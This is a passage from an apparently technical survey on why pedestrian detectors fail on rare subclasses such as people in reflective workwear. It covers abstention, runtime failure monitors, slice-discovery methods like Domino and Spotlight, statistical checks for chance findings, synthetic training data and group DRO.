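Developers can also use the classifier's confidence as a warning. The classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the decision to a person or another system. Abstaining usually raises the average accuracy of the remaining answers, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups.

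Suppose a classifier has to decide whether each of 10,000 image crops shows a pedestrian, and all of them do.

| | Other clothing | Reflective workwear | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 8,800 | 30 | 8,830 |
| Confident and wrong | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Unsure and right | 804 | 70 | 874 |
| Unsure and wrong | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Accuracy if it always answers | 98.0% | 50.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy if it abstains when unsure | 99.8% | 33.3% | 99.1% |

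Abstaining raises the average accuracy by two points but lowers the accuracy for reflective workwear by almost 17 points. For this group, the classifier is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A misleading cue can cause this. If the classifier relies on pavements to recognise pedestrians, it may predict with high confidence that a crop from the middle of roadworks contains nobody.

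Jones and colleagues give a general explanation of the effect using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive when its answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. They prove that if a group's margins form a symmetric bell curve, abstaining more often raises the group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below. For example, with a mean margin of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 40% without abstention and 32% if the classifier abstains whenever its confidence is below 1.

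They tested this on five collections of images and text, each with a known misleading cue. On CelebA, accuracy for blond men started below 50% and fell further as the classifier abstained more. On three others, including chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs but no support device, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between these two grew from 12 points to 20.

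These figures cover only the cases the classifier answers, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more errors. If a person decided every unsure case in the table correctly, errors on people in reflective workwear would fall from 100 to 60, and errors on everyone else would fall from 196 to 16. The small workwear group's share of all errors would therefore rise from 34% to 79%. Jones and colleagues did not examine the downsides of abstaining, which depend on whether anyone is available to take over.

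Abstaining worked better with networks trained by group DRO, which had similar accuracy across groups even before abstaining. Their accuracy on the worst group rose consistently as they abstained more. But this training requires group labels, which developers do not have for a subclass they have not noticed.

A pedestrian detector cannot really abstain. When it discards a bounding box because the confidence is below the threshold, the rest of the system receives the same output as if nobody were there.

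### Monitors for perception in 2026

Recent tests confirm that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to missed people. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used monitors to reject photographs in which YOLOv8, a widely used detector, might have missed someone. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in a standard collection of everyday photographs. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of images and counted only the people in the images it accepted. Three unfamiliarity monitors raised the share found to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Their AUCs for distinguishing images with a missed person from those without were between 0.525 and 0.543.

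Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on images labeled by whether the detector had found everyone. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. It raised the share of people found to 84.5%, with an AUC of 0.929. On cartoons, sketches, bad-weather photographs and other unusual images, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best unfamiliarity monitor.

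The comparison favors the trained monitor, because the unfamiliarity monitors learned only from successes. It still shows that the networks' features contain a lot of information about misses that has little to do with novelty, but the monitor may not work for rare subclasses, which provide few misses to learn from. The monitor also learned from the detector's own training images. If the detector had memorized the few people in reflective workwear among them, those images would have been labeled "safe".

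Monitoring is harder on driving data. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests a monitor meant to recognise when a LiDAR detector has missed a road user in the 50 metres ahead of the car. The monitor summarises the activity in the detector's early and middle layers over four successive frames. Its AUC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame and 0.617 for a method based on distance to training examples. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include one that is easy to detect.

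When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised false alarms on 75.9% of the frames without one. The test contained 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, so there would be about 872 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. An alarm would raise the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to just under 4%. The test used two frames per second, so false alarms would come more than once a second on average. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a supplement to other evidence. It does not identify which object the detector missed.

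Combining several monitors does not solve the problem either. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the conditions the detector was designed for. The second compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training data. The third compares values from the detector's last layer with those recorded for correct detections. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images.

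| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Design conditions | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Detector's last layer | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch a share of the errors equal to the share of images it rejected. By that standard, the first two monitors were barely better than chance on this test, while the third caught about twice as many errors as chance would. Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of all the images.

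The image-property monitor caught every error on images with added noise. But at the mildest noise level, it rejected 99.8% of the images, even though the detector was right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues call failures on images that resemble the training data "in-distribution errors" and assign them to monitors of the third kind. Many failures on rare subclasses would be in-distribution errors.

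### When no one can answer in time

Paterson and colleagues recommend a second opinion for images with a low commonality score, but getting one takes time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second, so a person cannot check a doubtful detection before the car has to react, and the response has to be automatic.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of such responses. Several different AI models analyse the scene at once, and if one disagrees strongly with the others, the system ignores its output. If a second monitor detects an object unlike the training data, the car switches to simpler software that groups LiDAR points and classifies the groups by fixed rules about size and shape, such as a cylinder for a pedestrian. If that isn't enough, the car can reduce its functions or make an emergency stop. Remote operators handle problems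 that the car can't resolve.

The evaluation of this design so far is qualitative, and rare subclasses could get past both monitors. If all the models learned from data with few people in reflective workwear, they may all miss the same person and so agree. The second monitor looks for objects outside the training distribution, but this person may be inside it. The rule-based software would help, since a person's shape does not depend on the color of their jacket, but the car switches to it only after a warning. Fixed rules can also fail on rare cases, such as someone crouching or pushing a wheelbarrow.

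Stopping is the simplest response, but it isn't always harmless. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but a spike in their requests to remote staff for confirmation created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo told a later hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks failed too.

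Although the power cut did not involve rare subclasses, it shows that many cars can request help at once when they meet the same unfamiliar situation. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will then have too few people. More frequent false alarms would make this worse, and at the rates that Yatbaz and colleagues report, a car that stopped or called for help at every alarm could hardly drive at all. A milder response, such as slowing down slightly, disrupts driving less per false alarm, but a car that gets an alarm on most frames would drive slowly nearly all the time.

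Weak warnings are more useful when they do not require immediate action. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring for gradual shifts across many inputs as well as for single unusual inputs. Aslam and colleagues' system records the sensor data whenever either monitor raises a warning, so that developers can examine the scene and add it to the training data. A false alarm in this system, as in Jiang and colleagues' method, uses only storage and a person's time. But if only warnings can start a recording, the scene will not be saved when the car fails to detect someone and neither monitor raises a warning.

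## Searching test data for groups that fail

A labeled test set shows developers every pedestrian the detector missed, whether or not a monitor raised a warning, but it doesn't show whether those pedestrians have anything in common. To find out, developers can divide the test data into slices, which are sets of examples that share a characteristic. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of photographs of vintage cars. A slice can be a subclass, such as people in reflective workwear, or it can include examples from several classes, such as everything photographed at night.

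### Listing, reviewing and searching

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find groups of test images that a classifier often gets wrong. People can list subclasses in advance and label the test images by subclass, an expert can review the classifier's errors, or a program can search for groups with many errors.

Listing subclasses gives a score for each one, including those with too few errors to attract attention. Only the test images need the extra labels, and a professional body can set the definitions so that developers report comparable results. But a list can't reveal failures on groups it leaves out, and in medicine, new treatments can make it outdated. The work also grows quickly when attributes are combined, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations.

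Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, automate the labeling. Safety experts choose the attributes, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing color and how much of the body is hidden. CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, labels each pedestrian with these attributes. A search program then ranks the combinations on which the tested vision model makes the most errors. CLIP labels portraits well but does worse on street scenes, where people may be distant, badly lit or half-hidden.

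Like mixed clusters, wrong labels make a failing group look better than it is. Suppose again that a detector misses 50% of people in reflective workwear and 2% of everyone else, and that 60% of the people whom CLIP labels "workwear" really wear it. The miss rate under that label will be only 30.8% (0.6 × 50% plus 0.4 × 2%). Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with a formula that, in its simplest form, is

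true miss rate = [m₁·q₀ − m₀·(1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the observed miss rates with and without the label, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of people in each of those groups whom CLIP labelled correctly. If q₀ is 99%, m₀ is 2.48% and the formula returns the true miss rate of 50%. The formula assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss the people whom CLIP mislabels. The researchers found that this doesn't always hold, which is unsurprising because a half-hidden person is hard for both networks. Developers also have to estimate q₁ and q₀ by checking some of the labels by hand.

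An expert can find failing groups by reviewing errors, without a list of subclasses to check. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem this way. But the reviewer has to notice a pattern, and a rare subclass may supply only a handful of the errors.

An automatic search can cover more images than a person can, but someone still has to work out what the images in each group share. The search also finds a group only if its images lie close together in the features it searches. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own center. They ran it on a classifier's features for each class and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, cases with a chest drain made up 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference a reviewer would probably notice. For limb X-rays, the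 two clusters had nearly the same shares of metal hardware and of joint disease, even though the classifier did far better on hardware than on joint disease.

Like the commonality score, all three methods miss a group that is absent from the test images.

### How Domino searches

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. It has three steps.

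First, CLIP or a similar network turns each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The same network can also turn a phrase into an embedding, and the embedding of a picture of a dog on a beach is close to that of the phrase "dog on a beach". For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the researchers also trained such networks on medical data and the accompanying reports.

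Second, a mixture model sorts the images into slices. It assumes that each slice has a typical appearance, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. For an image with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ, the model computes

P(S₁)·P(z|S₁)·[P(y|S₁)·P(ŷ|S₁)]^γ + … + P(Sₖ)·P(z|Sₖ)·[P(y|Sₖ)·P(ŷ|Sₖ)]^γ

P(S₁) is the share of images in slice 1, and P(z|S₁) measures how well the embedding fits that slice. The program adjusts the slices to maximize the sum over all images of the logarithms of these values. The exponent γ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to appearance.

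Suppose two slices of pedestrian images are the same size, and the classifier gets 5% of slice A and 80% of slice B wrong. It also misclassifies a new image whose embedding fits A three times as well as B. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, so the image has a 75% probability of belonging to A. With γ = 1, the comparison is 3 × 0.05 against 1 × 0.80, which gives an 84% probability that it belongs to B. With γ = 10, it almost certainly belongs to B. A high γ therefore produces slices with many errors, but the images in them may have little else in common.

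Third, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which leaves whatever sets the slice apart from that class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrases.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method by creating 1,235 settings with slices that they knew a classifier failed on. Some planted slices were rare subclasses that made up 1–10% of their class in the training data. Others had wrong labels or involved a misleading cue. Domino accurately identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices in ordinary photographs, the correct name or a synonym ranked first among the phrases 34.7% of the time and in the top ten 57.4% of the time.

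Domino missed almost two thirds of the failures, even though its developers had made sure each one existed. They warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

The choice of embedding greatly affected Precision@10, the share of the ten images most typical of a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. With real trained classifiers on ordinary photographs, general-purpose embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own features. This fits the earlier finding that training on broad labels can blur the subclasses within a class. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a misleading cue, probably because a network that relies on a cue has to represent it. For misleading cues, simply grouping the images by correct label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model.

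### Spotlight and plain clustering

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the classifier's own features for one region at a time where its loss is high. Each image gets a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from a center:

weight = max(1 − τ·distance², 0)

The program adjusts the region's center and τ, which sets how narrow the region is, to maximize the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least a minimum, which the researchers set at 2% of the images for vision models, so that the program can't pick out just a few bad errors. To find another region, it reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and repeats the search.

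Plain clustering doesn't use the errors, so it can split one failing region among several clusters. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster from a mixture model fitted to the features alone. On a face dataset where the network had to predict gender, the spotlights picked out groups including side views, young children and shadowed faces. The dataset had no labels for side views or shadows.

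The minimum spotlight size is a problem for very rare groups. Among 10,000 pedestrians, the weights would have to add up to at least 200, so a group of 50 people could supply at most a quarter of the total. d'Eon and colleagues tried smaller spotlights but could see nothing in common among the images in them. They also point out that Spotlight can reveal systematic errors but cannot show that a model has none.

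### Real data and newer methods

Planted slices show whether a method can find a known failure, but not whether it finds anything useful in ordinary data. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* tested a version of Domino that works without the correct labels, so hospitals could also use it on new images. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, fitted 15 groups to about 22,000 chest X-rays and assigned another 22,000 to the same groups. The classifier was around 90% accurate on most groups but less than 60% accurate on some. Dividing the X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, such as sex, age and other conditions, revealed no groups with accuracy that low.

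The average group has about 1,500 images, so gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The failing groups are harder to identify, because they did not match any of the recorded attributes well. The method also uses the classifier's predictions, with γ = 10, so a group may consist largely of images on which the classifier was unsure.

The skin-lesion results in the same study have a similar weakness. The classifier was right on only 5% of one group of 738 images, but just 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all of the roughly 700 errors must have been harmless lesions that it called malignant. Any group made up mostly of positive predictions would have low accuracy where the disease is so rare.

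Written records can help identify what a group shares. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* adds radiologists' reports and technical data about each X-ray to Domino's embeddings. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which only 2% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart were side views. Precision@10 was 0.62 with images alone, 0.76 with images and technical data, and 0.91 with technical data alone. Picking misclassified images at random would have given 0.30.

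The technical data did so well because they include the direction of the X-ray, but no such record exists for a pedestrian's jacket. The failing group also made up 20% of the test images (60 of 300). At 2%, it would have had only six. When the researchers planted wrong labels instead, only three of the seven combinations of data did better than randomly chosen misclassified images.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that describing a slice with a separate network such as CLIP may not reveal why the classifier failed. They use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the predictions on misclassified images, clusters these images by their concept values, and reports which concepts define each cluster.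 In one cluster of misclassified land birds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and nearly all medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

The researchers compared several methods on data with known failures. These are the Precision@10 scores for a concept bottleneck model trained in two stages.

| Test data | Domino | Sohoni and colleagues' clustering | Spotlight | k-means | CB-SLICE |
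|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Konforti and colleagues suggest that k-means does badly because it ignores errors, and Spotlight because a high loss does not distinguish one kind of failure from another. CB-SLICE did best or about equal best on all four, but it needs a complete set of concept labels. If nobody has labeled reflective clothing, it can't identify reflective clothing as the cause, so it shares the main weakness of a list. It also clusters only the errors, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds on similar images. For example, the network correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, even though this group counted as a known failure.

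### Searching among single objects

A detector may miss one of ten pedestrians in a street scene. Methods that evaluate whole images count the entire scene as a failure, which makes it hard to tell what was different about the missed person. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines each object separately, including missed objects and false positives.

A language model first lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others from descriptions of the images. A second model, which processes both images and text, then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a condition. The last step tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. If the error rate climbed from 20% at a score of 0.6 to 50% at 0.9, the slope would be 1.0, well above the required minimum of 0.2.

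They tested GH-ESD on a new collection of more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to 21 kinds of failure in segmentation (marking an object's exact outline). For detection, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2, which searches combinations of simple tags. For missed objects alone, the scores were 0.79 and 0.72. Whole phrases may work better because a tag such as "hidden" can't express that a person is standing in front of a bicycle.

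The test was easier than a real search because the researchers corrected every detector error that did not belong to one of the defined failures. GH-ESD also keeps the steepest slope it finds in any window of at least five objects, so a few chance errors could produce a false alarm. A stricter version, which uses rank correlation, gave almost the same results even after a correction for testing many conditions. There were too few examples of cars almost completely hidden by trees to decide either way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistics may not reveal a failure that is rare in the test data.

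Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.72 or less. One possible reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched images drawn from the training set, in which the failing groups are rare. In the official validation set, the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

### What people conclude from a slice

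Developers need a description of a failing group before they can collect more pictures of it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people can provide one. They showed 15 computer science students slices of 20 images each from a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs. For each slice, the students had to describe the group on which they thought the network failed.

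The researchers then looked for up to 40 test images that matched each description, whether or not the network had classified them correctly. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
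|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. So slice discovery can help people, although more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted most of the images were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs look for errors. A description such as "broccoli on pizza" can fit every image in a slice but name a group on which the network does well, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people.

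The students also interpreted the same slices differently. Three students saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, they described three different groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues similarly criticize Domino and Spotlight because it is not always clear what the members of a slice have in common. Johnson and colleagues argue that disagreement can be useful if a team treats each description as a hypothesis and tests it. They also suggest that future tools show users examples that contradict the users' descriptions.

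### Failures that appear by chance

Some groups look bad only because they are small. Suppose a classifier is exactly 90% accurate on each of 15 groups, and that the test set has 50 images from each. The probability that it gets 40 or fewer of the 50 right in a given group is

P(40 or fewer right) = the sum of C(50, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1⁵⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 40 ≈ 0.0245

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 50. If the groups don't overlap, the probability that at least one of them shows an accuracy of 80% or less is

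1 − (1 − 0.0245)¹⁵ ≈ 0.31

A developer would therefore have a 31% chance of finding a "failing" group even though all the groups are equally easy. With 100 groups, the chance would be about 92%. Slice discovery makes the problem worse because it uses the model's predictions to form the groups and often favors misclassified images.

The best protection against a chance finding is to check it on fresh data. Developers write down a description of the suspicious group, collect 50 new images that fit it and run the classifier again. If the true accuracy is 90%, the chance of another result of 80% or less is only 2.5%. If the true accuracy is 70%, the chance is about 96%, so a gap that large will almost certainly show up again. A group with a true accuracy of 80% would score 80% or less only 56% of the time, so failing to confirm a smaller gap once does not prove that it was due to chance.

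The new images also have to be chosen without using the classifier's predictions. Domino forms its slices partly from labels and predictions, so applying the same sorting rule to new images can collect new errors and appear to confirm the finding. It is safer to have someone who can't see the predictions select every image that fits the description.

Developers who test many groups at once can also use a stricter standard for each. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age in data from an algorithm that predicts reoffending, and limited the expected share of false findings among the flagged groups to 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets the same kind of limit with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests.

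With 15 groups and a limit of 10%, this procedure flags a single suspicious group only if the probability of a result that poor by chance is at most 0.1/15, or 0.0067. Getting 40 of 50 right is not poor enough; the classifier would have to get 38 or fewer right. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains that when no group really fails, every flag is false, so the limit also caps the chance of flagging any group at all. The stricter standard makes real failures in small groups easier to miss.

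New examples of a rare subclass take time to find. If 2% of pedestrians wear reflective workwear, someone would have to look through about 2,500 pedestrians to find 50 who do. Johnson and colleagues saved time by having CLIP rank the images by how well they matched each description, then checking the top results by hand. For pedestrians, this method could hide some of the detector's failures, because the people CLIP fails to recognise at a distance or in poor light may be the ones the detector misses too.

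## Changing the data or the training to protect rare subclasses

Once developers have confirmed that a detector fails on a particular group, such as people in reflective workwear, they can add examples of that group to the training data or make the existing examples count for more during training. To add examples, developers must first identify the group. Some training methods don't require this, but they usually protect the group less well.

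### Collecting and repeating real examples

The most direct remedy for a rare subclass is to add photographs of real people who belong to it, but finding them in ordinary recordings takes a long search. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, avoided the search by filming volunteers with wheelchairs, canes and walkers outdoors. Their labels distinguish nine categories, including people who push an empty wheelchair and people who push an occupied one. Groups that most street datasets label only as "pedestrian" can therefore be scored separately. But staged recordings tend to repeat the same people and places, so a good score on them may not carry over to other streets.

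Extra examples do not always help the group they show. Targeted labeling at Waymo greatly improved the detection of large vehicles, but when Paterson and colleagues added pictures of white cats, most of the gain was on dogs. It therefore makes sense to check that a network does badly on a rare group before adding examples of it. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) checks both how common each pedestrian attribute is and how well a network recognises it before generating any pictures.

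Developers can also oversample, which means showing the network the same rare pictures more often. If 200 of 10,000 training pedestrians wear workwear, showing each of those 200 pictures 49 times per pass gives them the same total weight as the other 9,800. Much less repetition can be enough. In the earlier example of two rules, the rule that recognised rare cases had the better average once they made up about 2% of the data, and showing each rare picture three times would raise a share of 1% to almost 3%. But repetition adds no new people, so a network can memorise the 200 pictures and still miss the next person in a reflective jacket.

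### Generated pedestrians

Simulators and image generators can produce images of any number of new people, with exact labels, but a detector trained on generated images may do badly on real ones. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) measured this gap by rebuilding recorded driving scenes in a simulator, so that the real and simulated images showed essentially the same things. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100, for a detector that locates objects in three dimensions.

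| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw simulation | 6.9 |
| Simulation that a generator made realistic | 33.9 |
| Real | 37.6 |
| Real and realistic simulation together | 38.6 |

Since the scenes were the same, most of the gap must have come from how the images looked. The gap can be very small when the synthetic image is an altered photograph. Pais, Faccio and Clausen (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, simulated low light by matching the noise of the camera's sensor, and a person detector scored about the same on these images as on real dark ones. This approach can produce night images from daytime photographs of pedestrians, but not images of wheelchair users from photographs of people on foot.

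In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) generated pedestrians by putting many different faces on a single 3D body. They trained the detector YOLOv7 on several mixtures of images and tested it on real street scenes from the KITTI and BDD100K datasets.

| Training images | Average precision on KITTI | Average precision on BDD100K |
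|---|---|---|
| 6,000 real | 88.0 | 67.3 |
| 6,000 real and 6,000 synthetic | 91.7 | 70.0 |
| Half real, half synthetic, with fewer real images | 45.1 (3,000 real) | 54.9 (4,000 real) |

Adding synthetic images to the real ones raised the score, but replacing real images with synthetic ones lowered it. The drop to 45.1 is puzzling because the mixture that scored 91.7 was also half synthetic. A test with 3,000 real images alone would have shown whether the synthetic images or the loss of real ones caused the drop.

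The gain of about three points may partly reflect longer training. Every network made 50 passes through its data, so the one trained on 12,000 images had twice as many updates as the one trained on 6,000. Bhowmick and colleagues report that all the networks had stopped improving by the end of training. However, *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) shows how much training length can matter. It compared training with and without generated images at two training lengths.

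| Class | Real only | With generated images | Real only, twice as long | With generated images, twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 42.2 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Motorcycle | 37.7 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 44.6 |
| Bicycle | 37.1 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 43.4 |

For pedestrians, training longer on real images helped more than adding generated ones, and it reduced the benefit of adding them from 4.6 points to 0.4. For bicycles, most of the benefit remained. This fits the idea that generated images mainly help where real examples are scarce, but a single comparison can't establish it.

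None of these figures measure performance on a rare subclass of pedestrians. Bhowmick and colleagues' method varies only the face, so a generated child has a child's face on the same body as everyone else. Just 35 of the 24,000 faces used to train the face generator belonged to people over 70. The added images also lowered a LiDAR detector's scores, from 48.0 to 45.2 on KITTI and from 34.4 to 27.5 on another dataset. Bhowmick and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the simulated and real sensors sample object shapes.

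Generated camera images also need accurate bodies. A generator that makes a simulated street look real can turn a pedestrian around or swap left and right limbs. In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr (2026) reduced such errors by giving the generator a map of each person's body, which raised the share of joints in roughly the right place from 67% to 81% for people within 15 metres. They then added about 900 generated frames to the KITTI training images, in nine versions that differed only in how the generator had drawn the scene. Versions with more accurate bodies produced better detectors, but even the best made almost no difference compared with training on real images alone, and less accurate ones lowered average precision by 1.0 to 3.9 points. They also note that their standard body model does not fully represent children or mobility aids, so the method is less suited to some of the groups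 that most need extra images.

Filtering out bad generated images helps. In *VERIA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe kinds of construction vehicle (such as excavators and cranes), motorcycle and bicycle. An image generator painted these into real street scenes, and the program estimated matching LiDAR points. One automatic check rejected objects that were the wrong kind, in implausible places or visibly flawed, and another rejected objects of the wrong size. Between 71% and 77% of about 550,000 candidates passed both checks.

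On real test data, a camera-LiDAR detector improved from 54.0 to between 58.8 and 60.3 on bicycles, and from 28.4 to about 30 or 31 on construction vehicles. In two versions of the experiment, the bicycle score was 60.3 with both checks and about 58 with neither. For a LiDAR-only detector, unfiltered objects gave worse results than copying real objects from one scene into another.

The scores are for whole classes, so they don't show whether excavators improved as much as cranes. Lee and colleagues left out emergency vehicles because the validation data contained only one such vehicle, seen in many nearly identical frames. Generated images are most attractive for groups this rare, but these groups have too few real examples to test whether the images helped.

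*WheelPose* (2024) reported that training on simulated wheelchair users improved both the detection of people and the estimation of their posture. A more recent dataset, *SYNTHUA-DT* (Luna Romero, Abreu de Souza and Serpa Andrade, 2025), has the same lack of testing. Its 22,412 simulated images show people with mobility aids in a digital copy of Curitiba, Brazil. The paper's abstract claims better recognition, but its introduction states that the work does not include training or evaluating a model. The dataset may still be useful.

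A better score can also come from the wrong behavior. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. They inserted adults and children who step out from behind a vehicle, and after each round of training they generated more of the cases the models still failed. The share of test scenes without a predicted collision rose from 39.0% to 76.5% for one model and from 26.1% to 57.9% for another.

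Each scene had a control version with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. Unnecessary braking in the control scenes stayed at or below 1.3%. When the researchers left the controls out of the training data, the collision-free share rose to 94.4%, but only because the car braked indiscriminately. On a real vehicle, safe passages rose from one in five to four in five. With so few trials, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

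### Minimising the worst group's error

If nobody can get more examples, developers can change what the training minimises. Group DRO averages the error within each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

worst-group loss = the largest, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) · [the sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the n_g images in group g]

Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on most pedestrians and 0.9 on the 2% in reflective workwear, while another has losses of 0.2 and 0.3 on the same two groups. Ordinary training favors the first network because its overall average loss is 0.116, compared with 0.202 for the second. Group DRO favors the second because its worst group loss is 0.3 instead of 0.9.

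Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), who adapted the method to deep networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight q_g. At every step the network reduces the weighted loss, and the program multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · L_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 1, far larger than developers would normally use, training might go like this:

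| Step | Loss, everyone else | Loss, reflective workwear | New weight of reflective workwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 81% |

In the first step, exp(0.9) is about 2.2 times exp(0.1), so the weight on pedestrians in workwear rises from 50% to 69%. By step 4, the network does slightly worse on the other pedestrians than on those in workwear, and the weight starts to move back. If 200 of 10,000 pedestrians wear workwear, a weight of 81% makes each of them count about 200 times as much as each of the others.

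Memorisation can make group DRO ineffective. A network that fits all its training images has almost no loss on any group, so changing the group weights achieves nothing. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO improved results on new images only when they restrained the network more than usual, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping the training early.

### Retraining on estimated subclasses

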